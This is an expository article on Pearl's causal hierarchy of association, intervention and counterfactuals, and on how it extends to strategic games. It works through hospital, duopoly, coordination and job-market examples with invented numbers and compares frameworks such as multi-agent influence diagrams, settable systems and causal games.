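# Pearl's causal hierarchy in strategic games: association, intervention and counterfactuals among players

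## The three kinds of causal question, and what a game adds

Pearl's causal hierarchy, named after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, sorts questions about cause and effect by the kind of knowledge needed to answer them. It has three rungs, which some papers call layers or levels. The first rung, association, concerns what goes with what. The second, intervention, concerns what happens if somebody acts. The third, the counterfactual, concerns what would have happened had things been different, given what did happen. Pearl's short note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* illustrates the rungs with what we can learn about a disease from a symptom, whether taking aspirin will cure a headache, and whether a headache went away because of the aspirin.

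Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several people choose, with each person taking the others into account. Such decisions often raise causal questions. A bidder in an auction may ask what she can infer from a rival's bid, what would happen if she bid higher, and whether she would have won if she had. The usual examples of the hierarchy are medical, but games differ from them because players, unlike diseases, can revise their plans when someone else's plans change.

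### A treatment, a recovery and a hidden severity

Imagine a hospital, with invented numbers. Half its patients have a mild form of an illness and half a severe form. The doctors can see which, and they treat two in ten of the mild cases and eight in ten of the severe ones, but the hospital's records leave severity out. Out of every ten patients, this many recover:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
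| Mild | 8 | 9 |
| Severe | 2 | 5 |

The treatment helps both groups. Write X for treatment and Y for recovery, each 1 for yes and 0 for no.

A rung-one question has the form P(y | x), the probability that Y = y among cases where we observe X = x. Four in five treated patients are severe cases, so their recovery rate is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.58. For the untreated it is 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.68. Treatment correctly predicts a lower chance of recovery in these records, because treated patients are more likely to be severe cases.

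Questions on rung two have the form P(y | do(x)), where do(X = x) stands for an intervention that sets X to x from outside and cuts X off from its usual causes, here the doctors' judgement. If the hospital treats everybody, half of those treated are severe cases, and the share who recover is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. If it treats nobody, the share is 0.50. The treatment therefore raises recovery by 20 percentage points, even though treated patients in the records had a recovery rate 10 points lower than untreated patients.

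Rung three supposes an action while also conditioning on what actually happened, which may conflict with that action. In P(y_x | x'), the subscript marks the outcome Y would have had under do(X = x), and x' is the treatment that actually occurred. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) describes this as the outcome under the intervention among units whose observed treatment was x'. For example, four in five untreated patients are mild cases, so their recovery rate had they been treated would be 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.82. The recovery rate with treatment is therefore 0.58 among patients observed to take it, 0.70 if everyone is given it, and 0.82 for the untreated patients had they received it.

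An observed comparison can also make a treatment look helpful when it is harmful on average. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) constructs a case in which some patients have a hidden natural resistance to a disease. Of those who take a drug for it, 74% survive, against 32% of those who do not. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% if no one did. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest, and physicians prescribe it mostly on a symptom that only resistant patients show. A rung-three calculation supports the physicians' decisions. Only about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug, while roughly nine in ten of the untreated survivors would have died if they had taken it.

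### Structural causal models and the three steps

A structural causal model gives all three kinds of question a definite answer. As Bareinboim and colleagues define it, the model has four parts: background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables of interest; an equation for each variable of interest, which fixes its value from its direct causes and from background variables; and a probability distribution over the background variables. The background variables are the only source of chance, so their values determine the values of all the variables of interest.

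For the hospital, let a fair coin U_S decide severity, and let U_X and U_Y be ten-sided dice. The equations are:

- S ← severe if the coin U_S lands heads, mild otherwise
- X ← 1 if U_X is at most 2 (mild) or at most 8 (severe), and 0 otherwise
- Y ← 1 if U_Y is at most the number in the table for that severity and treatment, and 0 otherwise

We can think of U_Y as the patient's constitution, with robust patients having low rolls. The intervention do(X = 1) replaces the second equation with X ← 1 and leaves the other two unchanged.

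If a patient went untreated and did not recover, the probability that she would have recovered with treatment is P(Y_{X=1} = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Pearl's procedure for computing it has three steps.

1. Update the background variables on the evidence, a step known as abduction. Severe cases that go untreated and fail to recover make up 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.08 of all patients, and mild ones 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.08, so she is equally likely to be either. If severe, she rolled anything from 3 to 10. If mild, she rolled 9 or 10.
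2. Change the equation for X to X ← 1 (action).
3. Recompute Y with the updated background (prediction). A severe patient now recovers on a 3, 4 or 5, which is three chances in eight, and a mild one on a 9, one chance in two. The average is 7/16, or about 0.44.

The answer of 0.44 depends on her keeping the same roll. Suppose instead that each patient has two independent dice, one for the course of the illness without treatment and one for its course with treatment. The records and the results of any trial would look the same. But a bad roll on the first die is no evidence about the second, so the answer becomes 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.70. No experiment can decide between 0.44 and 0.70, since no patient goes through the same illness twice. *What is a counterfactual*, an elementary introduction on LessWrong, also attributes the extra difficulty of rung three to the need to know whether the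 imagined run gets the same die roll or a fresh one.

Some counterfactuals are easier than this. The figure of 0.82 is the same with one die or two, and the hospital could calculate it without knowing any equations. Half the patients receive treatment, so the 0.70 from a trial must be the average of the 0.58 in the records and the unknown figure for the untreated, which is therefore 0.82. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that information from lower rungs almost never determines the answer to every question on higher rungs, but it can still determine the answers to some.

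There is no such obstacle to moving down the hierarchy. Removing the evidence from a counterfactual question leaves a question about an intervention, and removing the action as well leaves one about association. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point in terms of models. Rung one needs only a Bayesian network, which is a graph with a probability table for each variable given its parents (the variables with arrows pointing to it). Rung two needs a causal Bayesian network, in which the arrows must also run from cause to effect. Rung three generally needs a structural causal model. Averaging out the background variables of a structural causal model yields a causal Bayesian network, which is also a Bayesian network, so each model can answer whatever the simpler ones can. A causal Bayesian network can't always answer rung-three questions, since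 the one-die and two-dice hospitals share the same network but differ in their counterfactuals.

Bareinboim and colleagues note that Maudlin has questioned whether rung two (intervention) is meaningful, and that Dawid has questioned whether rung three (counterfactuals) is. They reply that anyone who accepts that a structural causal model can represent the domain has also accepted all three rungs.

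### Players, strategies and equilibrium

The hospital's doctors make decisions, but the model describes how they prescribe with one equation that stays fixed whatever else changes. This is normal practice. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) treat every agent other than the learner as part of "the environment" and say openly that they are setting aside the subtleties of several agents. Pearl comes closer to a game in his note when he asks what happens if a shop doubles its price. Past sales cannot show this, because customers will react to the change. But an experiment with the new price could measure their reaction, just as it would measure a drug's effect. The problem is different when the people who react are also, with good reason, working out what others will do.

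A game has players, each with a set of available actions. Each player's payoff is a number that measures how good the result is for that player, and it can depend on everyone's actions and on chance. Players also differ in their information, or what they observe before they act. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions based on that information. The rule may be random, as when a goalkeeper dives left half the time. A best response is a strategy that gives a player the highest expected payoff (the average over all the randomness) given the other players' strategies. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone.

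*Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (Koller and Milch, 2001) describes a game between two neighbors, Alice and Bob. Alice is thinking of building a patio, but a tree in Bob's yard would block its view of the ocean, so she considers poisoning the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether it is sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor.

This version of the example leaves out the patio and uses invented numbers. A poisoned tree always gets sick, and an unpoisoned tree gets sick with probability 0.2. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9, or 0.3 if the doctor comes, and a healthy tree survives. Bob gains 10 if the tree lives, and Alice gains 10 if it dies. Poisoning the tree lowers Alice's payoff by 4 because of the risk and trouble, and Bob pays 4 if he calls the doctor.

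The doctor's visit cuts a sick tree's chance of death by 0.6, which is worth 6 to Bob, so his best response is to call exactly when the tree is sick. If he does that, poison raises the tree's chance of death from 0.06 to 0.30. That increase is worth 2.4 to Alice, which is less than the cost of the poison, so she leaves the tree alone. These two strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If Bob never called, poison would raise the chance of death from 0.18 to 0.90, which would be worth 7.2 to Alice, and she would use it.

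Alice therefore has to know Bob's strategy to find her own best one, whereas Bob, who sees the state of the tree, can ignore hers. Koller and Milch call this dependence strategic relevance. It is often mutual, as in matching pennies, where two players each show a coin and one wins if the faces match, the other if they differ. Whatever pair of faces they plan to show, one of them would rather switch, and the only equilibrium has both choosing at random with equal odds. Other games have several equilibria, and the definition of equilibrium does not select one.

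### Decisions without a distribution

A multi-agent influence diagram represents such a game as a graph with three kinds of variable (Koller and Milch, 2003). Chance variables, such as whether the tree falls sick, have probability tables, as in a Bayesian network. Payoff variables are fixed functions of their parents. An arrow into a decision variable means that the player sees the value of that parent before choosing. Bob sees whether the tree is sick but not whether Alice poisoned it, so his decision has an arrow from the tree's sickness but none from Alice's poisoning.

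A decision variable has no probability table until a player chooses a strategy. Koller and Milch observe that a decision rule has the same mathematical form as a chance variable's table, so once every player has chosen a strategy, the diagram becomes an ordinary Bayesian network. Multiplying the tables for the chance and payoff variables by the decision rules gives the probability of any complete course of events, and expected payoffs can be calculated from these probabilities.

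*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) describes these diagrams as the first synthesis of Pearl's account of causation with game theory. That somewhat overstates how causal the diagrams are. Hammond and colleagues place them between association and intervention, the first two rungs of Pearl's hierarchy, because a decision works like an intervention but the arrows among the other variables need not be causal.

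The missing table matters because players fill it in according to the rest of the model, as the tree doctor's fee shows. The fee enters only Bob's payoff, and payoff variables have no arrows out of them, so in an ordinary causal model changing the fee could not affect the tree. But if the fee rises from 4 to 7, the doctor is no longer worth calling. Alice can work this out as well as Bob can, so she now does better by poisoning the tree, and its chance of dying rises from 0.06 to 0.90. Causal models normally assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay the same, and Hammond and colleagues point out that this assumption fails in games.

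They also extend the diagram to rungs two and three, calling the extensions a causal game and a structural causal game. Games raise two questions that the hospital example did not. The first is what seeing, doing and "would have" mean when some of the probability tables are themselves choices. For example, the effect of a higher fee on the tree depends on whether Alice hears of the rise in time. The second is whether the rungs stay distinct. Best responses tie together tables that an ordinary model lets vary freely, so knowledge from a lower rung might answer more questions on a higher rung in a game than in the hospital.

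## Two competing firms: one event, three answers

In a Cournot duopoly, two firms make the same product and choose their outputs, q1 and q2, at the same time. Suppose the price is a − q1 − q2, where a measures the strength of demand, so the price falls as the firms make more. Each unit costs 1 to make. Demand is weak (a = 7) in half of all years and strong (a = 13) in the rest. The firms know which kind of year it is when they choose, but an analyst who later studies the records sees only the two outputs.

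Firm 1's profit is its margin on each unit times the number of units, or (a − 1 − q1 − q2) × q1. For any given q2, the profit is zero if firm 1 makes nothing. It is zero again if firm 1 makes a − 1 − q2 units, because the price then only covers the cost. Between those points profit follows a parabola, which peaks halfway. Firm 1's best response is therefore

q1 = (a − 1 − q2)/2

and firm 2's is the same with the firms swapped. Each firm makes half a unit less for every extra unit it expects from its rival.

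In a Nash equilibrium both formulas hold. Substituting one into the other gives q1 = q2 = (a − 1)/3. In a weak year, each firm produces 2, the price is 3, and each firm makes a profit of 4. In a strong year, each firm produces 4, the price is 5, and each firm makes a profit of 16.

### Firm 2's output when firm 1 makes 2

How much does firm 2 produce when firm 1 produces 2 units? If we just observe firm 1's output, the answer is 2 units, because firm 1 produces 2 only in weak years, when firm 2 also produces 2.

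For an intervention, suppose that a regulator orders firm 1 to make 2 in every year, and that firm 2 knows of the order when it chooses. The order replaces firm 1's best response with the equation q1 ← 2. Firm 2 still follows its own best response, so it makes (7 − 1 − 2)/2 = 2 in a weak year and (13 − 1 − 2)/2 = 5 in a strong one. The average is 3.5. (A rival that had not heard of the order would stay at 2 or 4, an average of 3.)

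Suppose that firm 1 in fact made 4. How much would firm 2 have made if firm 1 had been under a known order to make 2? Pearl's three steps apply as they did to the patient. Firm 1's output of 4 shows that the year was strong. We replace firm 1's best response with q1 ← 2 and recompute firm 2's output with demand still at 13, which gives 5.

The analyst faces no doubt like the one about the patient's die roll, because demand is the only background variable and firm 1's output reveals it. The analyst could even find the answer without the equations, by running a trial of the order. Half the years are weak, and in those years the order changes nothing, so the figure stays at 2. Since the trial's average is 3.5, the figure for strong years must be 5. The hospital could find its figure of 0.82 in the same way.

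Firm 2's output in each kind of year is as follows:

| Firm 1's situation | Weak year | Strong year | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free to choose | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Under a known order to make 2 | 2 | 5 | 3.5 |
| Under a known order to make 4 | 1 | 4 | 2.5 |

In the records, either both firms produce 2 or both produce 4, so a line through the data has a slope of +1. When firm 1's output is set by order, raising it from 2 to 4 lowers firm 2's average output from 3.5 to 2.5, a slope of −1/2. The signs differ because strong demand raises both outputs together in the records. An order to firm 1 doesn't change demand, so firm 2's output changes only in reaction to firm 1's.

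Confusing the two slopes would cost a firm money. Suppose that in a strong year an adviser who has seen only the records tells firm 1 that its rival always matches its output. If that were true, firm 1 would do best to commit publicly to an output of 3. It would expect firm 2 to make 3 as well, for a price of 7 and a profit of 18 instead of 16. In fact, firm 2 would respond by making 4.5, the price would be 5.5, and firm 1 would earn only 13.5. If firm 1 knew how its rival responds, it would commit to 6, firm 2 would make 3, and firm 1 would earn 18.

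The firms' outputs can also move in opposite directions without any orders, if the variation comes from one firm's own circumstances. A tax that raises firm 1's unit cost from 1 to 4 in a strong year leads to outputs of 2 and 5, the same outputs as under the order. *Equilibrium Causal Games* (Dadgostari and Nazemi, 2026) studies a more general case with the same reaction slope of −1/2. Each of the two agents has its own observed conditions and its own random disturbance, and the disturbances are independent with equal variance. With the observed conditions held fixed, the two outputs have a correlation of −0.80. A modeller who drew an arrow from each agent's conditions to its output, and none between the outputs, would wrongly expect a correlation of zero.

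An analyst cannot work out the −1/2 from the duopoly's records alone. Two firms that each set q = (a − 1)/3 and ignored each other would leave identical records, but ordering one to change its output would not affect the other's. To calculate the −1/2, the analyst must know the price formula and the costs, and assume that the firms maximise profit. Dadgostari and Nazemi report two linear games with the same problem. The games' covariances agree to within one part in ten billion, but the effect of one variable on another under intervention is 0.50 in one game and 0.20 in the other.

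### Equations that refer to each other

As a structural causal model, the market has three equations:

- a ← 7 if a fair coin lands heads, 13 otherwise
- q1 ← (a − 1 − q2)/2
- q2 ← (a − 1 − q1)/2

In the hospital example, we could compute severity, then treatment, then recovery. Here we need q2 to compute q1 and q1 to compute q2, so the arrows form a loop and the model is cyclic. *Settable Systems* (White and Chalak, 2009) explains that Pearl's definition of a causal model allows a loop only if the equations have exactly one joint solution for every value of the background variables. Without that condition, "the output firm 2 would have chosen" might refer to no number or to several.

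When each firm's output is a cause of the other's, the causal graph contains a loop. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021) point out in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* that a loop can describe the resting state of a process that has no loops when followed through time. Suppose that demand stays strong and each firm responds every year to its rival's previous output. If both start at zero output, they make 6 each, then 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and eventually settle at 4. Firms that choose only once have no such history, and each responds to the output it expects from its rival. White and Chalak take the loop less literally. In their treatment of a similar pair of equations from machine learning, one graph shows how the first variable responds to any given value of the second, another shows the reverse, and a loop appears only when the two are overlaid.

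The duopoly has a single solution because the two best-response lines cross once. Two straight lines can also coincide, or run parallel and never meet. Bongers and colleagues give a tiny model of each kind. If x ← y and y ← x, every pair with x = y is a solution. If x ← y + 1 and y ← x, there is no solution. They call a model uniquely solvable if its equations have exactly one solution for every value of the background variables, except possibly a set of values with probability zero. Linear equations meet this condition when a certain matrix has an inverse. For two variables that depend on each other, this means that the two slopes do not multiply to 1. The condition fails in the tiny models, where both slopes are 1, and holds in the duopoly, where the product is (−1/2) × (−1/2) = 1/4.

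Slopes this gentle also make feedback die away. In a strong year, the extra 6 of demand raises each firm's best response by 3 if its rival's output stays put. Each firm then cuts back by 1.5 because the other has added 3, adds 0.75 because the other has cut back, and so on. The sum 3 − 1.5 + 0.75 − … is 2, the difference between the equilibrium outputs of 4 and 2. Dadgostari and Nazemi prove, under some technical conditions, that there is exactly one equilibrium whenever best responses shrink differences in this way. The shrinking isn't necessary, since one of their examples has a single equilibrium even though repeated responses move away from it.

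A unique solution to the original equations is not enough to answer causal questions, because an intervention changes the equations. Bongers and colleagues give an example that, without its noise terms, is x ← y + z, y ← x and z ← −y. The only solution is zero for all three variables. After do(z = 1), however, there is no solution, because x would have to equal x + 1. To rule out such cases, they define a class of "simple" models, in which every subset of the equations has a unique solution whatever values the other variables take. In a simple model, every question on all three rungs has a single answer, and simple models keep most of the convenient properties of models without loops.

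The duopoly is a simple model, since fixing either output leaves one formula for the other, and its counterfactuals are also straightforward. Bongers and colleagues define counterfactuals through a twin model, with two copies of each variable of interest but only one set of background variables. In one copy firm 1 makes 4, as it actually did, and in the other it makes 2. Demand is strong in both, so firm 2 makes 4 in the first copy and 5 in the second.

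This theory applies to any system with feedback, from markets to electrical circuits, as long as someone supplies the equations. It does not include players or payoffs, so to find the effect of the tax on firm 1, we have to work out the firm's new best response ourselves and put it into the model.

### Best responses that never meet, or meet more than once

In matching pennies, the player who wants the faces to match has the best response x ← y, and the other player has y ← the opposite of x. No pair of faces satisfies both, just as no numbers satisfied x ← y + 1 and y ← x, so there is no equilibrium unless the players randomise.

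A coordination game has the reverse problem. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two firms must each adopt technical standard A or B. They earn 2 each if both adopt A, 1 each if both adopt B, and nothing if they differ. The best responses are now x ← y and y ← x, so it is an equilibrium for both to adopt A and also for both to adopt B.

Some interventions have clear results in these games even though we cannot tell from the equations what the players will do when left alone. If one player must openly show heads, the other knows which face to show. If one firm must adopt B, the other will follow. White and Chalak's settable systems are causal models built from such responses. Each variable serves both as a setting, with a value given from outside, and as a response, with a value determined by the players' aims. In the duopoly, one response function gives firm 2's output for any setting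 of demand and firm 1's output, and another does the same for firm 1. The modeller can also let both firms respond together to demand alone, which gives an output of (a − 1)/3 for each.

In White and Chalak's framework, causal claims depend on which variables respond together, a choice they call a partition. Firm 1's output is a cause of firm 2's when the firms respond separately, but when they respond together, demand is the only cause of either output. In matching pennies the separate responses exist even though a joint one may not, so the framework can still describe how each player would react to the other. Pearl's definition requires a unique solution, so it does not cover the game. An earlier generalisation by Joseph Halpern drops that requirement, but White and Chalak object that it also loses the function that gives each variable's value under an intervention.

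In exchange, the modeller has to supply a rule for every tie. White and Chalak give the example of an algorithm that fits a line to data by choosing the best slope for a given intercept. If the predictor is always zero, every slope fits equally well, so they choose a slope of zero because it is the easiest to store and compute. Similarly, when a coordination game has multiple equilibria and one is better for both players, they use convention to select that one. They admit that some games offer no such convention. For example, Ralph would rather go to a boxing match and Alice to the opera, but both would rather go together than apart.

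Settable systems treat payoffs in a way that is less convenient for questions about policy. A player's payoff function is an "attribute", a fixed feature that helps determine the responses but can't itself be a cause. Someone who wants to study the tax must first rewrite firm 1's cost as a variable.

Dadgostari and Nazemi make changes of this sort part of their framework. Their paper is a preprint from July 2026, so its proofs have had less scrutiny than those in the other two works, which both appeared in journals. Their equilibrium causal game includes the players, their actions, information and payoffs, an equilibrium concept, and a rule for selecting among equilibria. An intervention edits one of these parts, after which we solve the game again. For the duopoly, the edit could be an order to firm 1, a tax on it, or a change in who is playing. If firm 1 left the market, firm 2 would produce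 3 or 6, and if an identical third firm joined, each firm would produce 1.5 or 3.

The selection rule makes no difference in the duopoly, which has only one equilibrium, but it can determine the effect of a policy in a coordination game. Suppose that both firms use standard A, and a subsidy raises the reward for both adopting B from 1 to 3. The firms will switch to B if they always settle on the equilibrium with the highest payoff, but will stay with A if they keep the existing standard as long as it remains an equilibrium. Records from before the subsidy show only A, which is consistent with both rules.

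Dadgostari and Nazemi get a definite prediction by writing a rule for selecting an equilibrium into the model, but the prediction is only as reliable as that rule. It also depends on the equilibrium concept. They allow either Nash equilibrium or a "logit" version, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. If the players are erratic enough, the logit version has only one equilibrium, so no selection rule is needed.

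Their results cover fewer cases than their definition. They state the results only for "selection-stable" games, which seems to mean games where the intervention does not disrupt the selection rule. Their theorem on predicting the effects of interventions from data about linear games also excludes adding players and selecting among several equilibria. We therefore could not use the theorem to predict how the firms respond to the subsidy, even with perfect records of their earlier behavior.

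Hammond and colleagues need no rule for selecting an equilibrium, because they ask what holds in every equilibrium or in at least one. They consider settable systems perhaps the closest framework to their causal games, but note that a settable system must specify how players arrive at one equilibrium among many.

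## A job-market game: predictions and interventions when players choose their strategies

Hammond and colleagues explain their approach with a version of the economist Michael Spence's job-market game. A worker who wants a job at a firm is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, and she knows which she is. Before applying, she decides whether to go to university. The firm can see whether she has a degree but not whether she works hard, and it then hires or rejects her.

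The payoffs are as follows:

- The worker gains 5 if the firm hires her. University costs her 1 if she is hard-working and 2 if she is lazy.
- The firm gains 3 if it hires a hard-working worker and loses 2 if it hires a lazy one. It loses 1 if it rejects a hard-working worker, and nothing if it rejects a lazy one.

A degree doesn't make the worker more valuable to the firm, so it can only matter as a sign of whether she is hard-working. Let p be the probability that an applicant is hard-working, given what the firm can see. Hiring her is worth 3p − 2(1 − p) = 5p − 2 to the firm, and rejecting her is worth −p. These are equal when p = 1/3, so the firm hires if p is higher and rejects if it is lower. If the degree carried no information, p would be 1/2 and the firm would hire everybody.

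The worker cares about how much a degree improves her chance of a job. Since the job is worth 5, the degree must raise that chance by at least 0.2 to be worthwhile for a hard-working worker, and by at least 0.4 for a lazy one.

If we picture many such workers applying to the firm, there are three families of Nash equilibria:

| Equilibrium | Who goes to university | Chance of hiring a graduate | Chance of hiring a non-graduate | Worker's expected payoff |
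|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one attends | Nobody | Anything from 0 to 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Some attend | Half of the hard-working | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |
| Everyone attends | Everybody | 1 | Anything from 0 to 0.6 | 3.5 |

We can check the equilibrium in which some workers attend. All the graduates are hard-working, so the firm hires them. The non-graduates include all the lazy workers, who are half of the workforce, and hard-working workers who make up another quarter of it, so one in three non-graduates is hard-working. At that proportion the firm does equally well by hiring or rejecting them, so hiring 80% of them is a best response. A hard-working worker then gets 5 − 1 = 4 with a degree and 0.8 × 5 = 4 without one, so she is willing to choose at random. A lazy worker would get 3 with a degree and 4 without, so she doesn't attend. Neither the firm nor any worker can gain by changing strategy alone.

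The other two are families because each allows a range of values for one of the firm's hiring chances. When no one attends university, the firm never meets a graduate, so its rule for hiring graduates doesn't affect its payoff. No such rule would give a worker a reason to attend, since she is sure of a job without a degree. When everyone attends, the firm never meets a non-graduate, but its chance of hiring one can't exceed 0.6, because lazy workers would otherwise stop attending.

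### Strategies as variables

The diagram for this game has five variables: the worker's type, her choice of university, the firm's choice, and a payoff for each player. Hammond and colleagues call such a diagram a causal game if it becomes a causal Bayesian network whatever strategies the players choose, even foolish ones. This means the diagram must correctly predict the effects of interventions in every case. A structural causal game must likewise become a structural causal model.

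Fox (2024), in *Causality and Strategic Reasoning*, arranges these models by rung and by the number of agents, meaning decision-makers:

| | No agents | One agent | Many agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rung one | Bayesian network | Influence diagram | Multi-agent influence diagram |
| Rung two | Causal Bayesian network | Causal influence diagram | Causal game |
| Rung three | Structural causal model | Structural causal influence model | Structural causal game |

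Each model is a special case of the one above it and generalises the one to its left. For example, a causal game with no decisions is a causal Bayesian network.

These models leave out how the players arrive at their strategies. Hammond and colleagues therefore give every variable an extra parent, called a mechanism variable. Its value is the player's strategy for a decision, the probability table for a chance variable, and the payoff function for a payoff variable. Further arrows run from mechanism variables to strategies, because players consider the rest of the game when they choose. The graph includes one of these arrows only if changing the mechanism it starts from, with the others held fixed, could change which strategies the player might choose.

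In the job-market game, the firm's strategy depends on its own payoffs, the odds that a worker is hard-working and the worker's strategy. The worker's strategy depends on her own payoffs and the firm's strategy. No arrow runs from the firm's payoffs to the worker's strategy, because once she knows how the firm hires, its payoffs don't affect her choice. An arrow does run from the odds of being hard-working to her strategy, for the technical reason that if there were no lazy workers, a strategy could include any instruction for lazy workers and still be a best response.

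The two strategies point to each other, so the graph contains a loop, like the one between the outputs in the duopoly. But the loop includes only mechanism variables. The original five variables still follow in order, from the worker's type to the payoffs.

Mechanism variables also explain how the tree doctor's fee could affect Bob's tree, even though his payoff has no arrows out of it. The mechanism variable for his payoff has an arrow to his strategy, which has an arrow to Alice's.

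The model still needs an assumption about how players choose. A rationality relation supplies it by listing every strategy the player may choose for a decision, given the mechanisms that point to it. The usual assumption is that players may choose any best response. Players are often indifferent between strategies, as the firm is when one in three non-graduates is hard-working, so the relation can list several. Unlike a settable system, it needs no rule to break such ties.

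Hammond and colleagues call a set of strategies that satisfies every rationality relation a rational outcome. If players choose best responses and each has only one decision, the rational outcomes are the Nash equilibria. Other assumptions are possible, such as that players accept any strategy within a small margin of the best. But the framework assumes that all players know the true probabilities and payoffs, and Hammond and colleagues leave it to others to relax that assumption.

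### Predictions with several equilibria

What is the worker's expected payoff, given that she went to university? In the hospital, a question like this had one answer. In a game it may have a different answer in each equilibrium, and we may have no reason to favour one equilibrium over another. Hammond and colleagues therefore define the answer to a rung-one question as a set:

{ P^π(x | z) : π is a rational outcome with P^π(z) > 0 }

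Here π stands for a full set of strategies and P^π for the probabilities it produces. We discard every equilibrium in which the evidence z could not have occurred and calculate the answer in each remaining equilibrium.

Seeing a graduate rules out the equilibria in which no one attends university. If only some attend, every graduate is hard-working and gets the job, for a payoff of 5 − 1 = 4. If everyone attends, half the graduates are lazy, so the average cost of university is 1.5 and the expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. The answer is the set {3.5, 4}.

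We could also learn the worker's strategy instead of a single choice she made. If her strategy is to go to university whatever her type, only the equilibria in which everyone attends are possible, and the answer is 3.5. Observing only that she went to university is weaker evidence, because she might be one of the hard-working half in the equilibrium where only some attend.

Another of Fox's rung-one questions is whether workers with a degree are more likely to be hired. If only some workers attend, the answer is yes, because the firm hires all the graduates and 80% of the rest. In the other equilibria, all workers make the same choice, so there is no second group for comparison.

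An observation can rule out some equilibria even if it adds no information about the worker within any one equilibrium. Suppose we learn that an applicant has no degree. The probability that she is hard-working is 1/2 in equilibria where no one attends and 1/3 in those where some do. Suppose we also learn that the firm rejected her. Within any one equilibrium, this doesn't change the probability, because the firm knew only that she had no degree, which we already knew. But the firm never rejects a non-graduate when no one attends, so the rejection rules out those equilibria and reduces the set of possible probabilities from {1/3, 1/2} to {1/3}.

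### A compulsory place and a lottery

Now suppose the government makes the worker go to university. Her payoff will depend on how the firm treats graduates, which may depend on whether the firm knows she had no choice.

If the firm does not know about the intervention when it chooses its strategy, the intervention is post-policy ("policy" is the usual word for a strategy in papers on causal games), and we solve the original game before changing the worker's action. If the firm does know, the intervention is pre-policy, and we change the game before solving it. Hammond and colleagues stress that the difference depends on what the players know, not on the order of events, so a rule the government made years ago is still post-policy for a firm that has never heard of it.

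The answer to a rung-two question is again a set, { P^π(x_I) }. Here x_I is the outcome x under an intervention I, and π ranges over the rational outcomes of the game after the intervention. A post-policy intervention changes one of the original variables but not the other players' strategies, so the rational outcomes do not change. A pre-policy intervention changes a mechanism variable, and the players can change their strategies in response.

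Suppose first that the worker is forced to attend university and the firm doesn't know this. Forcing her to attend doesn't change whether she is lazy, so attending lowers her payoff by 1.5 on average. If some or all workers were already attending, the firm hires every graduate and her expected payoff is 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. If no one was attending, the firm may hire a graduate with any probability q from 0 to 1, and her expected payoff is 5q − 1.5. Her expected payoff can therefore be anything from −1.5 to 3.5.

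The preprint and journal version by Hammond and colleagues and Fox's thesis all list only the two ends of this interval, −1.5 and 3.5. That would be correct if the firm had to treat all graduates alike, but the equilibria they list allow it to hire graduates with any probability.

Seeing and doing differ here too. In the equilibrium where some workers attend university, a worker seen there has an expected payoff of 4, while a worker forced to go has an expected payoff of 3.5. The payoffs differ because only hard-working people choose to attend, so the observed group is selected, as in the hospital example. In the equilibria where no one attends, there are no graduates to observe, and a forced worker's payoff depends on a hiring rule that the firm has never had to use.

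If the firm does know about the compulsory place, it knows that graduates are as likely to be hard-working as lazy. Since 1/2 is above 1/3, it hires them, and the worker's expected payoff is 3.5. Telling the firm therefore can't hurt the worker, and it helps her in cases where the firm would otherwise have turned graduates away in equilibrium.

Hammond and colleagues' example of a pre-policy intervention is a lottery that sends half of all workers to university, whatever their type. The firm knows about the lottery, so it learns nothing about a worker's type from a degree and hires everybody. The worker always gets the job, which is worth 5, and has an even chance of going to university, which lowers her payoff by 1.5 on average. Her expected payoff is therefore 5 − 0.75 = 4.25.

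If the lottery were a secret, the firm would keep its old hiring rule. When no one was attending before, the worker's payoff is 5 if she loses the lottery and 5q − 1.5 on average if she wins, or 1.75 + 2.5q overall. That ranges from 1.75 to 4.25, and the other equilibria give values within the same range. The worker's expected payoffs are:

| | Firm does not know | Firm knows |
|---|---|---|
| Compulsory place | −1.5 to 3.5 | 3.5 |
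| Lottery | 1.75 to 4.25 | 4.25 |

In a model with one decision-maker, intervening on an action usually has the same effect as intervening on the strategy behind it. Hammond and colleagues point out that these interventions can have very different effects in a game, because other players may respond to a change of strategy that they know about.

### Observing a strategy and imposing one

The worker doesn't use the lottery in any equilibrium of the original game. A hard-working worker is willing to choose at random only if a degree raises her chance of a job by exactly 0.2, and a lazy worker only if it raises hers by exactly 0.4. The firm can't tell the two types apart, so it can't satisfy both conditions.

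If we observe a worker using this strategy, the set of predicted outcomes is therefore empty, because the observation contradicts the assumption that both players choose best responses. But the government can still impose the lottery, and we have just calculated the result. The imposed lottery replaces the worker's rationality relation, so only the firm still has to choose a best response.

Observing a strategy and imposing it can lead to different predictions even when the strategy is part of an equilibrium. Suppose we observe that the worker's strategy is always to attend. Attending must be worth her while even when she is lazy, so the firm can't be hiring non-graduates with a probability above 0.6. If the government imposes the same strategy and the firm knows, we can't infer this, because the worker attends whether or not it is worth her while. The firm might then be willing to hire every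 non-graduate. Her expected payoff is 3.5 either way, but a worker who secretly stayed away could expect at most 3 when the strategy is observed and as much as 5 when it is imposed.

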